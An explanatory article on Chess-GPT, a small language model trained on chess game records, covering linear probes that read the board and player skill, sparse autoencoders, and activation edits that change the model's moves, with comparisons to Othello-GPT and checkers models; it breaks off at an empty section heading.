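# Chess-GPT: Adam Karvonen's extension of the Othello-GPT world-model findings to chess

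## From Othello to chess: the open question and the model Karvonen trained

Chess-GPT is a small language model that plays chess by continuing the text of a game. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained the first versions over the winter of 2023–24 to follow up a result about the board game Othello. Other researchers had trained a model of the same type, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves, and had found that its internal numbers encoded the position on the board. The result was strong for a model trained on random games and much weaker for one trained on games between people. Karvonen wanted to know whether a model could form such an encoding from human games, and in a game with more complicated rules. (The similarly named ChessGPT, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, is an unrelated system.)

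### What a GPT does with a game record

A GPT is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them to raise the probability of the symbol that actually comes next in real sequences. Chess-GPT's sequences are PGN strings, the standard text records of chess games. A game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3. The notation usually omits the square the knight came from, and nothing in the string describes the board, so a person reading it has to replay the moves to find out where the pieces are.

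To play against such a model, a person gives it the record of the game so far, lets it generate characters until a move is complete, adds their own reply to the record, and repeats.

Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of 512 numbers in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. First the attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, adds the result of a further computation:

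x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the sum into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

Researchers look for information in the activations with probes, which are classifiers that take the activations as input and predict some fact, such as what is on a given square. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of learned weights W and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx). A non-linear probe adds another layer of computation. This makes it more flexible, but its results are harder to interpret, because a flexible enough probe could work out the position from a record of the moves. A linear probe can do little of this because the position is not a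 linear function of the moves, so if one succeeds, the network has probably computed the position.

### Othello-GPT and its two training sets

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times after a player places it.

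Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two 8-layer GPTs on Othello games, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained the "synthetic" model on 20 million games of random legal moves and the "championship" model on about 112,000 human games. The human games came from two online collections, one of 7,605 games and one of 132,921, with a fifth of the combined set held back for validation. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

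| Othello-GPT version | Training games | Illegal top predictions | Lowest linear probe error | Lowest non-linear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 20 million | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Championship | about 112,000 | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Untrained | none | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The non-linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly from the synthetic model, while the linear probes did little better than on an untrained network. To test whether the model used the encoding, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

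Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained with the wrong labels. The model encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Since the players alternate, the direction in activation space that represents "black" on one move represents "white" on the next, so no single linear map can identify black and white across all moves. With the labels changed to mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for black, white and empty. Editing the model's internal board also became simpler. Adding one of the probe's directions to the residual stream reduced the errors to 0.10 per case, about as good as the earlier, more elaborate method.

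Nanda and colleagues did all of this on the synthetic model. For the championship model, the evidence was the non-linear probe's 9.4% error rate. That was more than five times the synthetic model's rate but far below the 25% for a probe on an untrained network, so the championship model had learned something about the board.

### Too few games, or the wrong kind?

Karvonen introduced Chess-GPT in a January 2024 blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, where he called Othello-GPT's weak result on human games a major caveat. Random legal games are easy to generate for Othello, but there is no such substitute for the data that matter for larger language models. For example, nobody can produce useful computer code by sampling uniformly from all valid programs. If a clean internal model of the world forms only under random sampling, the Othello result is little evidence about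 systems trained on what people write.

The synthetic Othello dataset is nearly 180 times larger than the championship one, and because its games are played at random, it includes positions that skilled players avoid. Either difference could explain the gap. Karvonen hypothesized that the championship model had been trained on too little data. Chess offered a way to test this because billions of human games are available online.

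An earlier chess model had provided some evidence for this. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer GPT on game records in a notation that writes each move as a starting square and an ending square. This notation let them give the model a game and the starting square of the next move, then check whether its top choice of ending square was legal. It was legal 74.0% of the time with 15,000 training games, 92.9% with 50,000, and 97.7% with 200,000. The kind of data stayed the same, so the amount clearly matters for legal play. They tested their models only through prompts like these and did not examine the activations.

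For the main experiment, reported in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen downloaded 16 million games from the public database of Lichess, a free chess server. He describes this as 120 times the size of the human Othello dataset, but that figure counts only the larger of the two Othello collections. The ratio is closer to 140 when measured against the games that the championship model trained on.

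Success in chess would prove that random games are not necessary, which was the more important question. But the experiment changes both the game and the amount of data, so success would not prove that the championship model failed for lack of games. Nobody in this comparison trained an Othello model on millions of human games or a chess model on only 112,000. Later work compares training sets within chess. The models Erasiel released in *chess-models* cover six of them.

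### The chess models

Karvonen trained two models on the Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both have 8 attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so the smaller one has the same overall shape as Othello-GPT. Neither received any information about the rules.

Chess-GPT differs from Othello-GPT mainly in its input. Each token is a single character rather than a whole move, and the vocabulary consists of the 32 characters that PGN strings need. The model therefore has to produce a move like "Nf3" in three steps and also get the move numbers and spaces right. According to Karvonen's post, a standard tokenizer with 50,257 entries would have added 25 million parameters, as many as the whole 8-layer model has. The input holds at most 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns (one move by each side). Every training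 batch began at the start of a game, so the model normally had the full history.

The 16 million games contain 6.5 billion characters. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 text blocks each, or roughly nine passes through the data. The 8-layer model took 72 hours on one RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs, and the 16-layer model took 38 hours on four. One person could afford to repeat the experiment, and Karvonen published the code, models and datasets.

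He also trained a 16-layer model on games by Stockfish, a free chess program that at full strength plays far better than any human. Stockfish played 5 million games as White at a rating of 3200, against versions of itself rated between 1300 and 3200. Karvonen reported in the post that the resulting model made legal moves 99.7% of the time. Its data are neither human nor random, so it is a second case in which purposeful play was enough to teach a model the rules. The Lichess models are the ones that bear on the Othello question, and their data also include the players' ratings, which makes it possible to look for an estimate of skill inside the model.

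### How well the models play

According to Karvonen's paper, the 8-layer model makes a legal move 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. If errors were independent, the smaller model would attempt at least one illegal move in about 15% of games in which it makes 40 moves, and the larger model in about 8%.

To measure playing strength, Karvonen played the models against Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting. With a win counted as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the 8-layer model had a win rate of 46% and the 16-layer model 64%. Because of the input limit, he stopped games after 90 turns and had Stockfish evaluate the position. A side ahead by more than 100 centipawns (one pawn) got the win, and anything closer was a draw. The first version of the post had counted all unfinished games as draws, which inflated the model's win rate, since Karvonen later found that Stockfish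 was winning 77% of them.

Win rates scored in this way translate directly into Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1+10^(-d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Solving for the rating difference d gives d = 400 · log10(E/(1−E)). A score of 46% therefore puts the 8-layer model about 28 points below Stockfish level 0, and a score of 64% puts the 16-layer model about 100 points above it. With 1,000 games per match, chance could shift either rating difference by about 20 points.

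Turning these differences into ratings requires a rating for the opponent. Stockfish's developers rate level 0 at 1,320 when it has 120 seconds per move. Karvonen could give it only 0.1 seconds, so he tested the effect by playing it against level 0 with more time. It scored 45% against opponents with ten times and a hundred times as long, a loss of about 35 points. He settled on a rating of roughly 1300, which makes the smaller model about 1270 and the larger about 1400. These numbers are on Stockfish's scale and are not directly comparable with Lichess ratings, which seem to run a few hundred points higher than those of other sites. They also apply only to games from the normal starting position, because the win rate drops sharply when a game opens with 20 random moves.

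### Why good play does not settle the question

A model could play well by reciting games from its training data. Karvonen checked 100 randomly chosen games played by his model, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training set. This rules out recitation as the main explanation but shows little more, because chess has so many possible games that almost any player who varies their moves a little will soon play a new sequence. A new sequence can also reach a position from the training data, since different move orders often lead to the same position.

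Li and colleagues had run a stricter test on Othello. They chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, which cut a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on the rest. Tested on the full range of games, the model still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Karvonen did not withhold games from training in this way for Chess-GPT's novelty check.

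A different weakness of the legal move rate is that it covers only the moves the model prefers. A model that imitates human players well will make mostly legal moves as a by-product, because humans choose sensible moves, but it may be less reliable on other moves. When Toshniwal and colleagues prompted their model with the piece that moved next in the real game, its top choice of destination square was legal 97.7% of the time. This fell to 91.9% when they prompted it with some other movable piece. When they took as many of its top choices as there were legal squares, only about 86% of those choices were legal.

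Evidence from Othello also suggests that a network can find legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes could read the full position with the layer at which the legal moves were settled. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were often settled first. The researchers suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are playable. This model's board encoding is beyond serious doubt, so a network can have both a representation of the board and shortcuts that bypass it.

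Shortcuts are harder to find in chess. A player may not castle if the king or rook has already moved, even dozens of moves earlier, and a pinned piece may not make any move that exposes its own king to attack, even though nothing in the recent text marks it as pinned. Karvonen was impressed that a model with only 8 layers could still find a legal move 80 turns into a game. In the paper, he treats board tracking as only a plausible explanation for the models' play. For stronger evidence, he examined their activations, and his best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

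## What probes read from the model: the board and the players' rating

To get the 99.6% figure, Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares at every layer. Each probe classifies its square as empty or as holding one of the six piece types from either side, which makes 13 classes. Its weights form a 512 × 13 matrix, with one column per class, and it predicts the most probable class.

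Karvonen trained one group of 64 probes for positions with White to move and another for positions with Black to move. He read the activations just before a move begins, because the correct board is unclear halfway through a move, for instance after the "f" in "Nf3". For White, he read them at the full stop after the move number, as at the end of "1.e4 e5 2.", and for Black, at the space after White's move.

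Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, and the model had seen none of these games in training. The games are longer than typical ones because his published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, discards those with fewer than 365 characters, about half of them, and cuts the rest to that length. This leaves about 33 turns per game, at roughly 11 characters per turn, so the results cover openings and middlegames but few long endgames.

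### How much of the accuracy comes from training

The best probe on the 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and the best one on the 8-layer model 99.1%. The figures were 74.7% and 75.0% for untrained networks of the same sizes.

A probe on a network with random weights can get three quarters of the squares right because much of the board is predictable. Half the squares are empty when a game starts, and captures empty more, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be right more than half the time. Many pieces also stay on their starting squares for a long time. Even an untrained network receives the position of each character in the string, which shows roughly how far the game has progressed, and a probe can learn what a typical board looks like at that stage.

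In a later paper, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) removed these easy cases by ignoring empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The linear probe scored 0.98 on the trained 8-layer model and 0.26 on an untrained one. That gap is better evidence than the gap between 99% and 75%, because guessing a typical board contributes little to either score.

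The results for individual pieces fit this explanation. On the untrained networks, Karvonen's probes had F1 scores of about 0.65 for kings and rooks but only about 0.49 for knights and bishops, which usually leave their starting squares earlier. On the trained models, the differences nearly disappeared. The 16-layer model's lowest score was 0.983, for the opponent's king, and the 8-layer model's was 0.973, for the opponent's rooks.

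This is a clear positive result for Karvonen's original question. His best probe is as accurate as the one Nanda and colleagues trained on the Othello model trained on synthetic games, even though it distinguishes 13 classes instead of three and his chess model learned from games between people. So a network does not need to train on random games to form a board encoding that a linear probe can read.

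Probe accuracy for the board peaks late in the network, at layer 6 of the 8-layer model. The 16-layer model does not reach a comparable level until about layer 12. Training rewards only the final prediction, so the deeper model gains nothing by working out the board early and then using the remaining layers to choose a move. In his first post, Karvonen took the pattern as a sign that the network computes many things in parallel. The board may also be present earlier in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

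### From squares to whole boards

A board with one misplaced piece is a different position, and possibly one with different legal moves. One reader of the first post pointed out that its headline accuracy, 99.2% of squares, was consistent with the probe getting only half of all boards completely right. (This figure came from the model trained on Stockfish games. The Lichess models scored 98.6% and 98.0% in the post, lower than in the later paper.)

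The reader's point follows from a short calculation. If the probe gets a fraction e of squares wrong, the average board contains 64e errors. Every faulty board has at least one error, so the fraction of faulty boards cannot be larger than 64e, and

fraction of boards fully correct ≥ 1 − 64e

The minimum applies if no board has more than one error. If errors occurred independently on each square, the fraction of boards with no errors would be (1 − e)^64, which is slightly higher.

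| Model | Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Boards fully correct, minimum | Boards fully correct, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 99.6% | 0.26 | 74% | 77% |
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2% | 0.51 | 49% | 60% |
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 99.1% | 0.58 | 42% | 56% |

The true figures are probably higher, because errors are likely to occur together. If the probe places a knight on the wrong square, it will usually be wrong about both that square and the one where the knight actually stands. If every faulty board had at least two errors, the 16-layer model's minimum would rise to 87%. Karvonen does not report a whole-board figure in the paper, so the published results show only that this model's figure is between 74% and nearly 100%.

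The model may also represent the position correctly in a form that the probe reads imperfectly. This would help explain how the 8-layer model can make legal moves 99.6% of the time when its probe may get as few as 42% of boards fully right. Most legal moves also stay legal if the model is wrong about one distant square.

### Mine and yours, or white and black?

Karvonen adopted the mine/yours encoding from the Othello work and states in his first post that Chess-GPT uses it too. The 99.6% figure cannot confirm this. When White is to move, "mine" always means white and "yours" always means black, so a probe used only on White's turns has the same task under either set of labels. The choice of labels matters only when one probe has to cover both players' turns.

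The paper does not make this comparison, but the appendix to Karvonen's first post does. He trained a single probe on every move with white and black labels, and it classified 86% of squares correctly, compared with 98% to 99% for the separate probes. This drop would be expected if the direction for "white" changes its meaning from one move to the next. The probe could still reach 86% without reading colours properly, because empty squares have no colour and a piece's colour can often be guessed from its location. A more direct test would train one probe on both players' turns with mine/yours labels. If Chess-GPT encodes pieces as mine or yours, accuracy should return to about 99%, but Karvonen does not report this test.

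Other chess models may encode colour differently. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model and used white and black labels on activations from both players' turns. Their linear probes still read the board reliably.

### Estimating the players' rating

The game records given to Chess-GPT contain moves but no ratings. But strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a model could predict moves better if it estimated the players' skill. A model trained on random Othello games would have no differences in skill to learn.

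Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating as a number. It used activations from between turns 25 and 35, because a player's strength is hard to judge from the opening alone. The average error was 150 Elo points, compared with 215 when he ran the same test on an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a probe with little information about their strength could still get fairly close by guessing near the middle. This narrow range made it hard to tell how much the trained model had learned about player strength.

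Karvonen then simplified the task to classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe for this task is a 512 × 2 matrix that produces one score for "low skill" and one for "high skill". Its accuracy was 90.5% on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on the untrained networks.

Leaving out players with middling ratings makes these numbers look better than they would on ordinary pairs of players. The published code sorts the games by White's rating into six groups of about equal size and uses only the lowest and the highest, which excludes about two thirds of the players. Everyone in the low group is rated at least 500 points below everyone in the high group, and the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player will score only about 5% across a 500-point gap. An accuracy of 90% on such extremes shows that the model roughly represents playing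 strength, but not that it can tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player, which Karvonen calls very difficult. He also doesn't report whether players with middling ratings fall between the two groups along the probe's direction, as they should if the model keeps a graded estimate. The only evidence on the middle range is the modest improvement from 215 to 150 points in the first test.

Here too, the untrained baseline is above chance, which is 50% for two equal groups. The extra 20 points probably come from surface features of the text. For example, captures and checks add characters to the record, and stronger players may produce more or fewer of them by turn 25. Karvonen was puzzled that the untrained networks' skill probes became more accurate at deeper layers, and he left this unexplained. He also warned in the first post that the probe might be detecting something that only correlates with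 skill.

The probe's output depends strongly on the moves themselves. In his second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports a later test in which he gave the model 4,000 games that opened with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of them as low skill. This is a sensible result, but the probe has only two classes, so it can't label a game as unlike anything in the training data.

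Unlike the board probe, the skill probe is most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' strength, and that this estimate then affects the choice of move in the final layers. The accuracy curves are compatible with this hypothesis but do not test it.

### Finding the board without labels

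Probes can find only what researchers have labelled for them. Sparse autoencoders take a different approach. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

x ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + b

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f measures how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant vector. Training pushes most of the f values to zero and uses no chess labels. If features that match pieces and squares still appear, the board is part of the structure of the activations and does not depend on the probe's labels.

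Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and more than 500 on the synthetic Othello-GPT. Each had 4,096 or 8,192 features for the 512 activations after layer 6. To measure "coverage", they took each fact of the form "there is a knight on f3", found the single feature that best predicted it, and averaged these best F1 scores. To measure "reconstruction", they collected features that were right at least 95% of the time about some piece on some square, used them to rebuild the boards of 1,000 new games, and scored the result by F1. The scores below are the best from any autoencoder.

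| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Chess scores slightly lower than Othello but far above the untrained baseline. Reconstruction scores are higher than coverage scores because many features represent a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, so they don't predict any single square well. The linear probes recover more of the board than the autoencoders do, so the autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations.

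The features also support the mine/yours encoding, since they usually describe the position from the point of view of the player to move. One of them is active when a knight stands on e2 with Black to move or on e7 with White to move. Both squares are one step in front of the opponent's back rank, so the feature seems to represent an opponent's knight in that place, whatever the opponent's colour.

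Karvonen and colleagues also trained linear probes for facts about the position other than piece locations. On the trained model, the probes had an F1 score of 1.00 for the right to castle and 0.96 for whether an en passant capture (a special pawn capture available for only one move) is possible. The scores were lower for pins (0.67) and for forks, where one piece attacks two others (0.68). Probes on an untrained network already score 0.89 for castling but 0.00 for en passant, so the en passant result is better evidence of what the model learned in training. The low score for pins is surprising because pins affect which moves are legal. The model may detect them after layer 6, store them in a non-linear form, or play without a general representation of them.

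A feature can also score perfectly without representing the position. Chess notation puts a "+" after any move that gives check, and Karvonen and colleagues had found 30 features that predicted check perfectly by their measure. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+" from records where White was in check. The king was still under attack, but the 30 features almost never became active, so they had been detecting the "+" rather than the position. Without the "+", the probability that the model made a legal move fell from almost 100% to about 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg would expect an even lower probability from a model with no information about the check, so some of that information must have survived outside those features.

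### A readable board in a model that plays badly

A study of checkers shows that a model can have a readable board without playing well. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained 8-layer models of the same design as Chess-GPT, one on 22,607 human games and another on 16 million games of random legal moves. Their linear probes classified each of the 32 playable squares as mine, yours or empty. The best probe was right on 86.6% of squares for the human-game model and 87.2% for the random-game model, against about 76% for an untrained network. That is an average of about four wrong squares per board, so the encoding is much weaker than in chess.

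Across 100 generated games, the human-game model produced 4,808 legal moves, while the random-game model produced around 100. Part of this gap may be due to the human-game model reciting games from its training data. It trained for 600,000 steps on so few games that it must have seen each one more than 2,000 times, and Joshi and colleagues do not report whether the games it produced were new. The scoring was also strict, since a single wrong character ended a game.

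Neither point explains why the random-game model could hardly play, even though probes could read the board from it as well as from the other model. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the later layers may not use it, or may use it badly. The same could in principle be true of Chess-GPT's far more accurate board and its estimate of the players' skill. To find out whether the model relies on them, a researcher has to change them and see whether its moves change to match.

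## Editing the board and the skill estimate inside the model

Karvonen changed what the probes read by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

x' = x + αp

Here x is the activation vector after some layer, p is one column of a probe's weight matrix, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. Each column belongs to one class on one square, such as "my pawn on c2". Subtracting that column from x lowers the probe's score for the pawn. If the model uses the same direction to choose its moves, it should play as if the pawn were gone.

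### Removing a piece from the board

In Karvonen's example, the model's most likely next move is a white pawn from c2 to c3. He deletes this pawn from a copy of the real board and subtracts the "my pawn on c2" vector from the activations. The PGN string stays the same, so the text still implies a pawn on c2. He then samples five moves from the edited model's probabilities and checks whether each is legal on the board without the pawn. He deletes the piece the model is most likely to move because, if he deleted another piece, most of the model's likely moves would still be legal, and legal moves would be weak evidence that the edit worked.

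Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, skips kings, since a legal position must have them, and covers White's first 30 moves in each game. It subtracts the vector at every character of the game record, not only where the new move begins. With its settings, the 5,000 test cases come from at most 200 games, so many are successive positions from the same game. This makes the results less certain than if each case came from a separate game.

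| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece removed | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece removed | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, only about 41% of moves are legal on the new board, because the model usually still moves the deleted piece. In the 16-layer model, the edit raises the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%.

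The lower scores on the original board are also expected, because removing a piece makes some new moves legal. With the c2 pawn gone, a queen on d3 can move to c2, but on the original board White's own pawn blocks that square. Such moves help rule out the possibility that the edit only makes the model less likely to move one particular piece, since its other moves would then be legal on both boards. The edited 16-layer model's legal move rate is 6.6 percentage points higher on the new board than on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves depend on the piece being missing. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%.

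After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probe no longer detected it, but the other white pawns also became less distinct. The vectors for different pawns probably overlap, so subtracting one weakens the others. Subtracting the same amount every time worked as well as any of the more elaborate methods he tried, which included gradient descent and choosing α separately for each case so that the probe's score for the piece reached a fixed target.

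In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the remaining errors come from a crude edit or from a poor internal board. A further test suggests the edit is to blame, because about 98% of moves were legal when he tried a range of edit strengths for each case and kept the best. That figure is an upper limit, and the method isn't usable in practice, because he picked each strength after seeing which moves came out. Each attempt also had only five random moves, so the best result will look good partly by luck.

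### Which layers use the board

The best edits to the 8-layer model changed its last four layers together. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time, which required a larger α:

| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

He compares these figures directly with the 90.4% from the main test, so the baseline of 41% without an edit should apply here too. Editing the last layer does almost nothing by this measure. This is expected if later layers work out new moves from the changed board, because no layers follow the last one. Editing the first layer is much worse than leaving the model alone. The model has probably computed little of the board by then, so a large change mostly disrupts its other work.

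Editing the board works best at the fifth layer, although the probe is most accurate at the sixth. The difference in accuracy is slight, and after the sixth layer the model has fewer layers left in which to use the edited board.

### A random vector of the same length

Any large enough change to the activations will alter a model's moves, so a proper test compares the probe's vector with an arbitrary vector of the same size. Karvonen does not report this comparison, but Davis and colleagues made it in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained their 12-layer model on 94 million Lichess games, with each move written as its starting and ending squares. They added up the probability the model gave to all legal continuations instead of sampling moves.

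They also deleted the piece that the model was about to move. Without an edit, the model put 41.0% of its probability on continuations that were legal on the new board, almost exactly Karvonen's baseline. The probe edit raised this to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the effect clearly depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. The results cover nearly 500,000 edits.

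Davis and colleagues could also move several pieces at once. After 1.e4 d5, their model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited the activations to put Black's pawns on d7 and e5, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. That move is legal but unusual, since the edited position is the one after 1.e4 e5, where most people would bring out the knight to f3. The edit changed the model's predictions to fit the legal moves in the new position, but it did not fully reproduce how the model would play in the real position.

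Vectors from sparse autoencoders worked far less well, barely improving on the 41% baseline. Davis and colleagues suggest that autoencoders learn whatever features help rebuild the activations, which need not match single pieces on single squares. Their autoencoders were also poor at identifying the board state, so the weak edits may be due more to these particular autoencoders than to the method.

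A fixed vector for "pawn on c2" is useful only if the model represents the pawn in much the same way however the game reached the position. Davis and colleagues found that activations for identical positions reached by different move sequences were more alike than activations for randomly chosen positions. The gap grew from about half a standard deviation in early layers to more than five in some of the last. Random positions are a weak baseline, because two routes to the same position usually share many moves. The growth with depth is more convincing, since it suggests that later layers depend increasingly on the board and less on move order.

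These edits are direct evidence that changing the board inside the model changes which moves it makes, though some researchers have since denied that boards found by probes have any causal role.

### Adding and subtracting skill

For the players' strength, Karvonen built a skill vector in two ways. One subtracts the skill probe's "low" column from its "high" column. The other, called contrastive activations, uses no probe. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, between turns 25 and 35, and took the difference:

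v = mean(x, strong players) − mean(x, weak players)

Karvonen sorted the games by White's rating, but chess servers usually pair players of similar strength, so the skill vector probably reflects the level of both players.

Karvonen added the vector at every character of the game record, mostly in the later layers, and kept the edit small enough that more than 98% of moves stayed legal. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0, starting either from the normal position or after 20 random moves. The table gives the results for contrastive activations, with the Elo gain calculated from the win rates.

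| Model and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Elo gain from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% | about 23 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% | about 36 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% | about 230 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% | about 155 |

In these games, Karvonen limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of 0.1 seconds. This is why the unedited models score 69.6% and 49.6% here, compared with 64% and 46% in the earlier matches, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

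In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the skill vector lowers the 16-layer model's rating by about 490 Elo points. This drop is limited evidence that the vector represents skill, because many changes could make a model play worse and Karvonen did not compare the vector with other disruptions of the same size. Requiring the moves to stay legal rules out only the crudest damage. The gains are stronger evidence because an arbitrary change is less likely to improve play.

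From the normal starting position, the gain is small. For the 16-layer model, it is about three times the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small effects. He suggests that the model had little room to improve because the average rating in its training data, 1690, is higher than its own playing strength. But 1690 is a Lichess rating, and the model's estimated rating of about 1400 is on Stockfish's lower scale, so the two may be close to equal. A simpler explanation is that the model was already playing about as well as it could.

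Random openings reduce the 16-layer model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the vector restores 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points lost, or 50%. The 8-layer model recovers 46% of its loss. Measured in Elo, both models recover slightly more than half of their loss.

Karvonen found contrastive activations more successful than vectors from the probe in every test. After random openings, the probe's vector raised the 16-layer model's win rate to 42.2%, almost as high as the contrastive vector did, but raised the 8-layer model's only to 24.7%. The reversed probe vectors reduced the win rate further than the reversed contrastive ones, to 7.9% and 3.8% in games from the normal starting position.

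### Is the model imitating weak players?

In Karvonen's explanation, Chess-GPT predicts how a game record would probably continue, not which move is best for winning. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. On this view, the skill vector works by making the game look like one between strong players.

The skill vector is good evidence that the main alternative explanation is incomplete. On that explanation, the model cannot handle strange positions, perhaps because it loses track of the board. But the vector is the same in every game, so it contains no information about where the pieces are or which move is best. The model must therefore already have had the ability that returned when the vector was added.

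It is less certain that the model suppressed this ability because it estimated the players' skill as low. If Karvonen's explanation is right, the skill probe should label such games "low skill", and it did so for 99.4% of them. But the probe has only two labels, so it might label strange games "low skill" for reasons unrelated to skill.

A reader of the second post suggested instead that random openings might make games more even whoever is playing, which would bring any strong player's win rate closer to 50%. Karvonen tested this with 5,000 games per condition between different levels of Stockfish. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start, 72.8% after 20 random moves and 67.5% after 40.

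Random openings therefore do not generally cancel out a difference in strength, although the stronger side always played White, which may have helped it. Even if they did, a drift towards 50% would not take a model from 69.6% to 16.7%. The control also cannot show why Chess-GPT does badly, because Stockfish calculates from the current position and a strange game history makes no difference to it.

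Karvonen reports no comparison between the skill vector and random vectors, which is the most important missing test. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the neural network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, compares each steering vector with 50 random vectors and chooses the strength of both by the same procedure. Using the same procedure would matter for Chess-GPT too, because Karvonen reports the best results from several layers and strengths.

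Random vectors may be too weak a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a test on a much larger chess model, with 270 million parameters. Changing the model's activations along a direction for pinned pieces altered its evaluation of positions. But a placebo direction, for the broader condition of a king and an enemy long-range piece being on the same line, had a larger effect at the same strength, though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The model's recommended move rarely changed.

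The skill vector could have a similar problem. Games between strong players may differ from games between weak ones in how orderly they look, as well as in skill. If the vector mainly makes a strange game look ordinary, it could improve play after random openings without changing any estimate of skill. A useful control would be a vector that separates common openings from rare ones among players of equal rating. If that vector restored as much playing strength, Karvonen's explanation would be in doubt.

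### Models that receive the rating as an input

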